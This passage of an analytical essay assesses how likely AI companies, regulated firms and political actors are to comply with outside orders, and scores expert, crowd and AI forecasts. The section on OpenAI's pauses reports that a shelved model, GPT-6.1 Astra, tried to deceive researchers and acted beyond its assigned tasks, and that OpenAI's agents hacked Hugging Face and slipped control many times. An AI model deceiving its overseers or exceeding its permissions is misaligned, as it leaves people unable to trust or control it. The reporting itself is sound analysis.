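Anthropic, the developer of Claude, divides formal power differently. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune describes the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through their own company, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

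Suppose the board votes to withdraw a profitable model and the chief executive objects. Public shareholders could not reverse the decision, since they can neither elect a majority of the directors nor outvote the founders. That leaves three formal routes:

- The directors change their minds, as OpenAI's did.
- The trust elects different directors, who then reverse the decision.
- Somebody changes the trust's powers, which have no end date but can be amended.

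The trustees could protect the vote or undo it, depending on their views. The amendment procedure deserves the closest reading because it limits how independent the trust can be. If the founders' votes alone could pass an amendment, the founders could take away the trust's power whenever they chose.

The founders' power is hard to remove. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do so without losing their 50.1% of the vote. They lose that share only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

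Trustees who own no stock have less reason than investors to give way when money is at stake. But three of the four directors who removed Altman had no shares in OpenAI either, and their decision was still reversed. A filing shows who can outvote whom, but not what the trustees would do if most of the staff threatened to leave and a rival offered to hire them all.

### Clearview AI's unpaid European fines

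Outside regulators have even less influence over a company that doesn't need their market. Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs from the web and sells facial-recognition searches to police forces. Five European data protection authorities fined it between 2022 and 2024.

| Country | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | No known payment |
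| Greece | €20 million (2022) | No known payment |
| France | €20 million (2022) | No known payment; the regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying |
| Britain | £7.5 million (2022) | Clearview appealed and won in 2023, but a higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | No known payment; Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

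Clearview's fines within the European Union total €95.7 million. The regulators also told the company to stop collecting local people's photographs or to delete the ones it had, and there is no public sign that it complied. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview, saying that the company ignored the EU authorities and that the authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions.

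Clearview argues that European data protection law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It took that argument to a tribunal in Britain, a lawful challenge that can count as compliance by appeal. The Dutch case can't count, because Clearview did not file an objection there and so lost the right to appeal.

The penalty formula for companies accounts for this behaviour well. The penalty, F, is €95.7 million, but the chance of punishment, s, is low, because European regulators can't seize American assets on their own and American courts generally don't collect foreign fines. If s is 2%, the fines deter Clearview only if it would gain less than €1.9 million by ignoring them. Obeying could cost it far more, because it would have to find the Europeans in the database it sells and remove them.

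The remaining enforcement targets individuals. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. The Austrian complaint could expose managers to arrest if prosecutors take it up and the managers travel to Europe. Regulators can also punish local organisations that use the service, which keeps Clearview out of the market but doesn't remove anyone's photograph.

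Clearview behaved differently where a court could enforce orders against it. In 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

At the end of March 2023, the Italian regulator also ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy almost at once, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service four weeks later. The regulator had the same legal powers in both cases, but OpenAI wanted Italian customers and Clearview had none to lose. Complying was also easier for OpenAI, which could satisfy the regulator without rebuilding its product.

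### xAI and two state laws

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, has asked federal courts to block two state laws. Both trial judges refused, and xAI appealed. Neither refusal ordered xAI to do anything new, but each left the law in force, so the company had to obey it while the appeal went on.

The California law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. It also objected that the law compels speech (PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). California has since asked the appeals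 court to uphold the trial judge's refusal to block the law (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

If xAI is right about the value of its datasets, obeying the law would reveal secrets that it couldn't recover by winning a later appeal, whereas a fine would be refunded. That would give xAI a strong reason to publish as little as it can argue the law requires. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has posted a document, but they can't tell whether the document is complete without knowing what data the developer used.

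The Minnesota law bars companies from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. The case moved quickly, as the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | xAI sues Minnesota's attorney general |
| 29 July | xAI asks for an emergency order |
| 31 July | The judge refuses it |
| 1 August | The law takes effect |
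| 4 September | The judge refuses a longer-lasting injunction, and xAI appeals the same day |
| 2 October | An appeals court puts the law on hold |

The trial judge relied mainly on xAI's delay of almost three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested to him that the harm was not immediate. He didn't discuss whether the law was constitutional. The appeals court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

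The law therefore bound xAI for about two months. Nobody has publicly established whether xAI obeyed it, or whether it has met the California law's requirements. The evidence on Minnesota consists mostly of xAI's own statements. In February the company said it blocks users from generating such images wherever they are illegal (The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). In its appeal it said its image tool has "rigorous protections", and it has begun suing users who it alleges bypass them (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Minnesota disputes this, and told the court that tools like Grok Imagine generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material.

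Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can break the law even if its filter works most of the time. If users make 10,000 attempts and the filter stops 99.9% of them, ten images get through. The maximum penalty is $500,000 per violation, so xAI could owe up to $5 million if each image counts as a violation. A forecaster would have to decide beforehand whether a company that tries to comply but lets ten images through has complied.

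The appeal also supports one of the indicators from the American government cases, the prospect of reversal. xAI's September defeat stood for only four weeks. A forecaster who had asked on 4 September whether xAI would be obeying the law at the end of the year would probably have to cancel the question, because the law is no longer in force.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work several times under its own safety rules. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face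 incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous hacking.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a second time from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). During this pause it also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

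These decisions had drawbacks for OpenAI. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which OpenAI has promised not to pass on to customers (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI also lost several weeks of training and a planned product in a very competitive market, but the loss was temporary, as it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

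Nobody outside OpenAI ordered any of this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI told the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 that this committee could halt a release, so the company faces some outside pressure to follow the policy. Even so, OpenAI made decisions that a company under a court order cannot make by itself. It chose the tests, judged the results and decided how long to stop. It was also rewriting the framework during the first pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

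These may not even have been adverse outcomes for OpenAI. If its leaders agreed that GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit to release, they were carrying out their own decision. A better test would be a case where the safety group or the board committee told the leaders to stop, and the leaders disagreed but stopped anyway.

The pauses should still raise the estimate that OpenAI would obey an outside order, but by how much depends on how often a company that intends to resist would also have paused. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 70% probability that a developer would obey, and thinks that an obedient developer would pause after such an incident 80% of the time. A resistant developer might pause nearly as often, because releasing a deceptive model invites lawsuits and loses customers. If it would do so 50% of the time, then

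P(obeys, given that it paused) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79

The pause has raised the probability only from 70% to 79%. If a resistant developer would pause 20% of the time, the probability would have risen to 90%. The more a pause serves the developer's own interests, the weaker it is as evidence of how the developer would treat an order that doesn't serve them.

The episode is better evidence of OpenAI's ability to stop training than of its willingness to do so. OpenAI has now stopped its most important training runs twice and restarted them. It also reports that a central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If a court ordered OpenAI to stop training, the company could hardly argue that stopping was impractical.

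### The Florida, California and federal proceedings

Three American authorities are now pursuing OpenAI, and one of them is also pursuing Anthropic. None of the proceedings has yet produced a finding against either company.

| Authority | Stage | What it alleges or is examining | What the company could be required to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | Sued on 1 June 2026; asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and released it without proper safeguards | Stop developing new models without independent safeguards; keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT; pay penalties |
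| California's attorney general | Sued on 16 November 2026 | OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public | Stop the risky activities; pay damages |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigating since the summer of 2026 | Possible violations of consumer protection law | Provide documents and testimony |

Florida's suit names Altman personally along with five OpenAI entities and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida has also widened an investigation to cover possible crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Apple's case weakly suggests that personal liability makes executives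 more careful. If it does, being sued personally gives Altman more reason to obey a Florida judge than a fine on the company alone would.

OpenAI has itself described incidents in which its models bypassed restraints, including the Hugging Face hack. California goes further, alleging that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". The courts will have to decide whether the incidents broke any law and whether that culture caused them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

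In its motion, Florida tried to use OpenAI's own statements against it. Earlier in September, OpenAI's head of global affairs had called for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), and Altman had spoken in favour of slowing down. Florida's lawyers therefore argued that the defendants had asked the government "to tie them to the mast" (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). The attorney general, James Uthmeier, invited Altman to join the request.

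OpenAI did not take up the invitation in its public reply. Its spokesman said that safety begins with what companies do themselves, and that policies should apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI has a reasonable business argument for industry-wide policies, since a rule that binds only OpenAI helps its competitors. A developer's support for regulation in general is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an order addressed to it alone.

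If the Florida judge grants the motion, a forecaster should expect OpenAI's compliance to differ between its parts. Anyone in Florida could check whether ChatGPT still admits children. Checking whether OpenAI was developing a model with "independent" safeguards would be much harder, because the work happens inside the company and the parties could argue for months about what "independent" means. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the judge may also find it easier to enforce limits on a service in Florida than on research elsewhere. The motion's breadth gives the company good grounds for an appeal, and a higher court could suspend the order before anyone learned whether OpenAI would have obeyed it.

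The FTC's investigation may produce evidence sooner. The agency has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These demands are not findings of wrongdoing, and a company may lawfully challenge one it considers too broad. But they have deadlines, and each company has to decide whether to produce everything or as little as possible. Apple's handling of its documents was part of why the judge came to distrust it.

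### How much a handful of cases can support

Only two of these cases involve a binding order from an outside regulator and a publicly observable response. Clearview ignored its European orders, and OpenAI obeyed its Italian one. These cases don't justify a base rate of 50%, because the two companies had such different reasons to care about Europe. A few more cases would not help much. Even if three developers in a row obeyed an order, the true compliance rate could still be 37%, which would produce that result about one time in 20.

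A single case can disprove a general claim. Clearview disproves the claim that a regulator in a rich democracy can always make an AI company pay its fines. OpenAI's board dispute disproves the claim that a valid vote settles a matter because nobody has the legal power to overrule it. Neither case shows how often fines go unpaid or valid votes are reversed.

The list is also a biased sample. Journalists write about companies that defy a regulator or fire their chief executive, but rarely about companies that quietly change a product because an official asked them to. This makes AI developers look more resistant than they are. Undiscovered evasion has the opposite effect, and the public can easily fail to learn whether a developer complied, as it did with xAI's two months under the Minnesota law.

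The largest gap in this evidence is that no court or regulator has yet made a leading developer abandon its most valuable model or stop training indefinitely. OpenAI gave up four weeks of Italian users in 2023 and a few weeks of training in 2026, and both times it could expect to resume. Accepting small, temporary losses is weak evidence that a developer would accept one that could put it permanently behind its rivals. If the Florida judge grants even part of the motion, OpenAI's response would be more informative than any of its voluntary pauses, because OpenAI would have chosen neither the rule nor its timing.

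## How well forecasters have done

Indicators are useful only if forecasters who rely on them do better than those who don't. Testing this requires forecasts made in advance and scored afterwards. The largest scored record on this subject comes from the United States. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, regularly surveys hundreds of academic colleagues and sometimes asks them how likely particular events are.

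### Experts expected twice as much trouble as occurred

After the 2024 election, Little compared the forecasts from four past surveys with what happened (*The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*). He kept 69 events that would clearly be bad for democracy, such as more than ten people dying in violence over an election result, and that had clearly either happened or not. An average of 254 experts had forecast each event. Their average forecast was about 45%, but only 22% of the events occurred. The gap was widest for the October 2024 survey, in which the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events occurred.

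Individual experts were accurate about events they considered very unlikely. Events they gave less than a 10% chance happened 3% of the time. But events they put at 40% to 50% happened less than a quarter of the time, and events they put above 90% happened only 61% of the time.

The median of all the experts' forecasts for an event is more informative:

| Median forecast | Events | Occurred |
|---|---|---|
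| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | About 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

The middle row is calculated from the others, since 22% of 69 is about 15 events. A median of 60% has therefore meant that an event probably won't happen. The only event with a median below 50% that occurred was the indictment of Hunter Biden, President Joe Biden's son, by the end of 2023.

To correct the forecasts for pessimism, Little fitted a smooth curve that converts each forecast into the rate at which events with similar forecasts had occurred. The individual forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.20. Taking the median reduced this to 0.17, correcting the individual forecasts to 0.14, and doing both to 0.10.

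Little compares these scores with the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. A harder benchmark is to answer 22% every time, which would have scored 0.17. The typical expert did worse than that, and the uncorrected median matched it. This benchmark is a little unfair because nobody knew the 22% in advance, but it shows that the experts were good at ranking events by likelihood and bad at assigning probabilities to them. The correction keeps their ranking and replaces their probabilities.

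Among the experts, specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, though they still overestimated the probability of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings did only slightly better than someone who always answered 50%. Experts who had completed at least ten of the surveys did better than those who had completed one or two.

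### The correction has barely faced new events

Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events that he used to score it, and he reports no test on others, so it would probably score worse than 0.10 on new events. He could have fitted the curve to three of the surveys and used it to predict the fourth. A curve fitted to the other three surveys would probably have corrected the October 2024 forecasts too little, because a larger share of the events in the earlier surveys had occurred.

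The events are also connected, as Little acknowledges. Many of the October 2024 questions were about disputes that were much more likely if Donald Trump lost, and he won. Suppose the race was even, and a violent dispute had a 50% chance if he lost and a 10% chance if he won. A forecast of 30% would have been right, but his victory would make it look pessimistic. If a dozen forecasts depend on the same election, they can all look wrong together, so some of the experts' apparent pessimism in that survey may have been bad luck.

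Two of the events still open in November 2024 offer a small check. Experts thought it very likely that the new administration would suspend at least one prosecution over the 2020 election or the Capitol attack of January 2021, and the correction hardly changed that forecast. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the remaining Capitol cases dropped. The experts also gave a median 50% chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, by the end of June 2025. The correction cut this to 14%, and she kept her job.

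Both results favour the correction, but two events can't establish that it still works. It could now be too optimistic, because if an administration does more of what experts fear than its predecessors did, a curve fitted to earlier years will discount warnings that have become accurate. When Bas and Stone fitted their model to elections before 1990, it similarly overestimated how willing later leaders would be to leave.

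### A forecast that Trump's victory left unresolved

Bright Line Watch's *America Confronts the State of Its Politics in 2024* (2024) states that "just 7% of experts" in the October 2024 survey thought Trump would concede if he lost. Read literally, that is the share of experts who expected a concession, which does not show how probable the experts thought it was. The group as a whole could have considered it anywhere from very unlikely to almost as likely as not.

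However, the survey asked each expert for the probability that Trump would refuse to concede within 24 hours of the Associated Press declaring Kamala Harris the winner. Bright Line Watch's later study of concessions, *Refusing to admit defeat?*, gives the median forecast of a refusal as 93%. The 7% is therefore almost certainly 100% minus that median, not a share of experts. The 24% given next to it for the public seems to be a share of people, from a Pew poll, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

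Because Trump won, nobody can score the experts' 93% forecast that he would refuse to concede a loss, or tell whether it needed the usual correction for pessimism. The same experts' other answers implied a median probability of 0% that he would overturn the result if Harris was declared the winner. A forecaster who asked them only about concession would have missed their near certainty that his refusal would not change who governed.

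One way to avoid an unresolved question is to ask about whoever loses. In 2020 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's probability forecasts without any betting, gave a 63% chance that either Trump or Joe Biden would concede by 17 November. Neither did (Metaculus, *Will either Joe Biden or Donald Trump concede*, 2020). That question was bound to resolve, but the forecast combined the chances of two very different candidates conceding. If forecasters thought that Trump had a 65% chance of losing and that Biden would concede 90% of the time if he lost, their 63% implied that Trump would concede about 48% of the time if he lost. Other assumptions about Biden would give a different figure for Trump.

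### The US Democracy Threat Index

Bright Line Watch launched a larger set of forecasts, the US Democracy Threat Index, on Metaculus on 11 December 2025. It began with 39 questions about possible damage to American democracy, each asked separately for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. Anyone can take part, and the most accurate forecasters share $10,000. Bright Line Watch tied each question to a democratic principle. For example, under the principle that losers publicly concede, it asks whether two or more major-party candidates for governor or senator will refuse to concede after losing competitive races.

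By August 2026, 11 of 37 potential events for 2025–2026 had occurred, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Four had happened before the launch. Of the other seven, five were the events forecasters had considered most likely, and two were events they had given probabilities of 7% and 13%.

Those results suggest the forecasters are good at ranking events, but it is too early to score their forecasts. A question resolves as Yes as soon as the event happens, but usually can't resolve as No until the period ends on 31 December. Until then, nearly all the resolved questions are ones where the event happened, so whoever gave the highest probabilities to everything would score best.

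The choice of questions can also bias comparisons between years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a blog post broadly favourable to the project, points out that Bright Line Watch wrote the questions in 2025 and then checked whether the same events had happened in 2021–2024. Questions written in 2025 will reflect the threats that worried people that year, so earlier years will tend to look calmer than they were. The comparison between 2025–2026 and 2027–2028 is safer because the questions were already fixed for both periods.

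### Experts, the Metaculus community and AI forecasters

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch put six of the index's questions to 568 political scientists. It compared their corrected median forecasts with those of the Metaculus community and of three AI forecasting systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch). All three systems had done well in forecasting tournaments. Preseen, for instance, came third among more than 1,200 human and AI entrants in Metaculus's cup for spring 2026. Those tournaments cover many subjects, so a high rank doesn't show that a system is good at predicting defiance.

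The forecasters nearly agreed that the president was unlikely to suspend the right to file habeas petitions in 2027–2028. They differed much more on concessions and court orders:

| Event | Corrected experts | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more losers refuse to concede, 2026 elections | 14% | 17% | 42% | 26% | 37% |
| The same, 2027–2028 | Not asked | 27% | 48% | 23% | 55% |
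| An official directs law enforcement not to enforce a court order, 2025–2026 | Not asked | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% |
| The same, 2027–2028 | 24% | 45% | 11% | 15% | 17% |

AI forecasters expected more refusals to concede in 2026 than people did, but fewer instructions to ignore a court in 2027–2028. They also disagreed with one another, as experts do, so no single number represents their predictions.

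The court-order question counts only cases where an official directs law enforcement to ignore a court order. It wouldn't count an official who obeys three months late, or whose lawyers argue that a plane had already left the country, so most of the violations that judges found in 2025 and 2026 would be excluded. A forecast of 19% therefore doesn't mean an 81% chance that the government will obey its court orders. A related question, whether a court would hold any part of the executive branch in contempt for disobeying a ruling, had already resolved as Yes for 2025–2026.

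Bright Line Watch also asked the experts what would happen after each event. If an official told law enforcement not to enforce a court order, they gave a 43% chance that nobody would carry out the order before the next president took office in January 2029. If a candidate for governor or senator refused to concede in 2026, they gave a 27% chance that either the loser or nobody would be sworn in by the end of January 2027.

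Multiplying the two steps gives the chance of a successful act of defiance, which is about 10% for the court order (24% × 43%) and about 4% for the concession (14% × 27%). The second number in each product is less reliable than the first. Bright Line Watch expects the experts to be too pessimistic here too, but it has no past conditional forecasts to correct them with. Some forecasters may also have failed to assume that the event had happened. FutureSearch clearly made this mistake in one of its explanations.

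### Disagreements about what counts

For many questions about 2025–2026, the forecasters disagreed about whether something that had already happened met the criteria. On court orders, for example, Preseen gave 67% for a period with less than six months left, but only 15% for the following two years. That gap is hard to explain as a prediction of how officials will behave, but it makes sense if Preseen thought a past incident might already qualify.

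Across all the questions, the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast also agreed more closely for 2027–2028 than for 2025–2026. The correlation between them was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, but 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no event could yet have happened. Part of the agreement for 2027–2028 comes from events that had already occurred in 2025–2026 and that everyone expected to happen again. Without those events, the correlation was 0.65, still more than twice the 2025–2026 figure.

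Human forecasters may also have changed how they read the court-order question. Their forecast for 2025–2026 was 77% when 45 people had answered (Metaculus' *Will the U.S. President or another executive branch official direct federal law* (2025)). A list beside Metaculus' *Will a U.S. federal court hold any part of the executive branch* shows it at 30% once 106 people had answered, and it was at 19% in August 2026. The shorter time remaining explains some of the fall, but probably not all of the 47-point drop from 77% to 30%. Some early forecasters may have assumed that the administration's conduct in 2025 would count.

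AI forecasters sometimes spotted evidence that other forecasters had missed. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Preseen put it at 100% and FutureSearch at 99%, because Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Metaculus then resolved the question as Yes. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled the question the community had put at 13%. The two apparent surprises in the index therefore arose because forecasters had overlooked events that had already happened.

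In other cases, Bright Line Watch thought the AI systems read the criteria too broadly. FutureSearch gave an 85% chance that the administration would alter or delay an important economic statistic, while Mantic gave 14%. One difficulty was whether a delay caused by a government shutdown counted. Metaculus annulled another question, on mergers approved after payments linked to the president, because the question misstated what two agencies do and depended on information that isn't public.

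Anyone combining forecasts should first ask each forecaster whether the event has already happened. If one thinks it has and gives 67%, while another thinks it hasn't and gives 8%, the average matches neither forecaster's belief and doesn't measure any real uncertainty about the future.

### The 2026 midterms as a test

The question about refusals to concede after the November 2026 elections avoids part of this problem, because nobody had lost yet when the forecasters answered. They could also consult a good record of how similar candidates had behaved. Bright Line Watch had searched for public statements by every Democrat or Republican who finished second in a contested race for Congress in 2020 or 2022:

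| Losing candidates | Conceded | Explicitly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, 2020 | 45% | 20% |
| Republicans, 2022 | 59% | 8% |
| Democrats, 2020 | 76% | 2% |
| Democrats, 2022 | 73% | 0% |

Over both elections, about 35% of losers did not concede, but only 8% explicitly refused. Most of the rest made no statement that the researchers could find, and this silence was especially common after heavy defeats. A forecaster who treated silence as refusal would have used a base rate more than four times too high. The researchers usually counted candidates who first refused and later conceded as having conceded.

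The rate at which losers refused to concede varied most from one election to the next in close races. Among Republicans who lost by less than five percentage points, 38% refused in 2020 but only 4% in 2022. If 15 Republicans lost such races and decided independently, the chance that two or more would refuse would be about 12% at the 2022 rate and about 99% at the 2020 rate.

The forecasts for 2026 can therefore be read as judgements about whether it would resemble 2020 or 2022. On these assumptions, a forecast of 17% implies a 6% chance that it would resemble 2020, and FutureSearch's 37% implies a 29% chance. There were good reasons to expect 2026 to resemble 2022. Both elections were midterms, in which Trump was not a candidate, and Republicans refused far less often in 2022 than when he was on the ballot and disputing his own defeat. But the count covers only candidates for Congress, mostly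 for the House of Representatives, and candidates for governor may behave differently.

Candidates' statements before the vote had also been a poor guide in 2022. That September, a dozen Republicans in competitive races for governor or the Senate declined to say whether they would accept the result, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *GOP Candidates Won’t Say If They’ll Accept Election Results* (2022). Yet Metaculus lists the answer to its 2021–2022 question as No, so at most one losing candidate met its criteria. Some of the dozen may have won, in which case they never had to decide whether to accept a loss.

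The answer for 2023–2024 is also No, but a forecaster who resolved the question in mid-November 2024 could easily have answered Yes. At that point two losing Republican Senate candidates, Eric Hovde in Wisconsin and Kari Lake in Arizona, had not conceded (Anchorage Daily News' *Two Republicans who lost their Senate races refuse to concede* (2024)). Hovde conceded a few days later, and Lake had released a video in which she seemed to acknowledge that she had lost.

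The Republicans lost heavily in November 2026. Trump accepted the results in an interview that night and only hinted at fraud some days later, when it was too late to organise a challenge, as Rothschild (2026) argues in *Why The Election Denial Movement Sputtered Out in 2026*. Most Republicans did not question the results (Klawans, *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*, 2026). Even candidates who had spent months predicting a rigged vote appeared to accept defeat, according to a Wired report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026).

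The hardest case to classify was Alaska, where Senator Dan Sullivan lost to Mary Peltola by 45.8% to 50.1%. On 16 November his campaign said it would let the count run until officials had certified the result (Rivas, 2026, *Sen. Dan Sullivan campaign says it won’t concede Alaska Senate race*). Meanwhile, the Justice Department was trying to stop Alaska from certifying some of the results, but it dropped its lawsuit before Sullivan conceded (Hutzler, 2026, *GOP’s Sullivan concedes Senate race after Alaska certifies Peltola’s win*). Both articles appeared in Democracy Docket, whose founder heads the law firm that represented Peltola.

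The Associated Press (AP) called Alaska's U.S. Senate race against Dan Sullivan on 17 November. He conceded a week later (Ruskin (2026), in *Sullivan, citing respect for the democratic process, concedes Alaska's U.S. Senate race*), one day after the state certified the result. He accepted the result but said he trusted investigations to answer "the questions that remain" (Hanson (2026), in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*). Certification is the formal outcome, so Sullivan never defied it, but a forecaster who counted refusals from the AP's call would have listed him as a refuser for a week.

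Doug Jones, a Democrat, also declined to concede the race for governor of Alabama on election night (Everett, 2026, *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*). A refusal a few hours after the polls close is weak evidence of a lasting one, and the race may not have been close enough to count as competitive. Such stories still left a strong impression. On 12 November, with several races undecided, the New York Times suggested that one might conclude refusals were "more frequent than ever" (quoted in Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given*, 2026).

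The evidence points to No, since Sullivan conceded and no two candidates stand out as having kept refusing to concede. A definite answer requires checking every loser of a competitive race against Metaculus's criteria. If the answer is No, the corrected experts have a squared error of 0.02, the Metaculus community 0.03 and Mantic 0.18. But one result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. A forecast of 14% implies an 86% chance of No and a forecast of 42% implies a 58% chance, so a No is only about one and a half times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. A No would also be one more success for the correction, on an event that Little did not use to fit it.

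The result is limited evidence about closer elections, because candidates who lost by a wide margin in many states at once had little hope that a challenge would succeed. A close election with Trump or his chosen successor on the ballot would be a harder test.

### Early-warning models of coups and democratic decline

Statistical models can cover every country at once, whereas experts and crowds can answer only the questions they are asked. In 2010 the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, published a model for forecasting civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises. It used only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. Partial democracies with bitterly divided factions were at the greatest risk. The model distinguished countries heading for a crisis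 from stable ones about 80% of the time, two years in advance, and it also did well on years the researchers had not used to fit it.

A model that is right 80% of the time still produces mostly false alarms when crises are rare. If two of 160 countries will have a crisis, and the model classifies 80% of each group correctly, it will on average flag 1.6 of the two countries that have a crisis and about 32 of the 158 that don't, so only about one alarm in 20 is real. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces the false ones, but the model then misses more crises.

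CoupCast, a One Earth Future foundation project that ran until 2021, made monthly forecasts of coup attempts from data that included each country's leaders, elections and past coups. Monthly risks are small even in unstable countries. A country with a steady 2% monthly risk has about a 22% risk over a year, so it may rank among the riskiest countries and still will probably have no coup attempt that year. A forecaster should judge such a model by whether coup attempts happen more often in the countries it ranks highest, not by whether the top country has one.

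The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which collects expert ratings of political systems, has published forecasts of democratic decline. Its researchers used machine-learning models with many indicators to estimate the chance that a country would drop at least one level within two years on a four-level scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. More inputs can reveal patterns that a four-variable model would miss, but they also make the model more likely to fit coincidences in past data. Many of the inputs are expert judgements. Research by Little found that pessimistic forecasters also gave American democracy lower ratings, so if experts' pessimism grows over time, the model could mistake it for decline.

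Published accuracy figures for these models can't be ranked against each other, because the models predict different events over different periods. The models also don't directly predict whether a powerful actor will accept a loss. A closed autocracy can't fall further on V-Dem's scale, so its measured risk of decline is zero even if its ruler would never accept defeat. A coup model likewise assigns a low risk to a ruler who has complete control of the army, even though that control would let him ignore an election. The forecasts are most useful as evidence about a single factor, such as whether the army is likely to act on its own.

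### Which method suits which question

| Question | Where to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries deserve closer attention? | An early-warning model | Most alarms are false |
| Will ordinary losing candidates concede? | Counts from the most similar recent election | Rates can change tenfold between elections |
| Will a named leader do something specific in the next year or two? | Experts' corrected median, checked against a crowd forecast | The correction comes from past years |
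| Has an actor already crossed a defined line? | An AI search for evidence, followed by a human ruling on the criteria | AI systems may read the criteria too broadly |
| Would an incumbent who has never lost step down? | A model such as Bas and Stone's, adjusted for facts about the person | Nobody can score the answer unless she loses |

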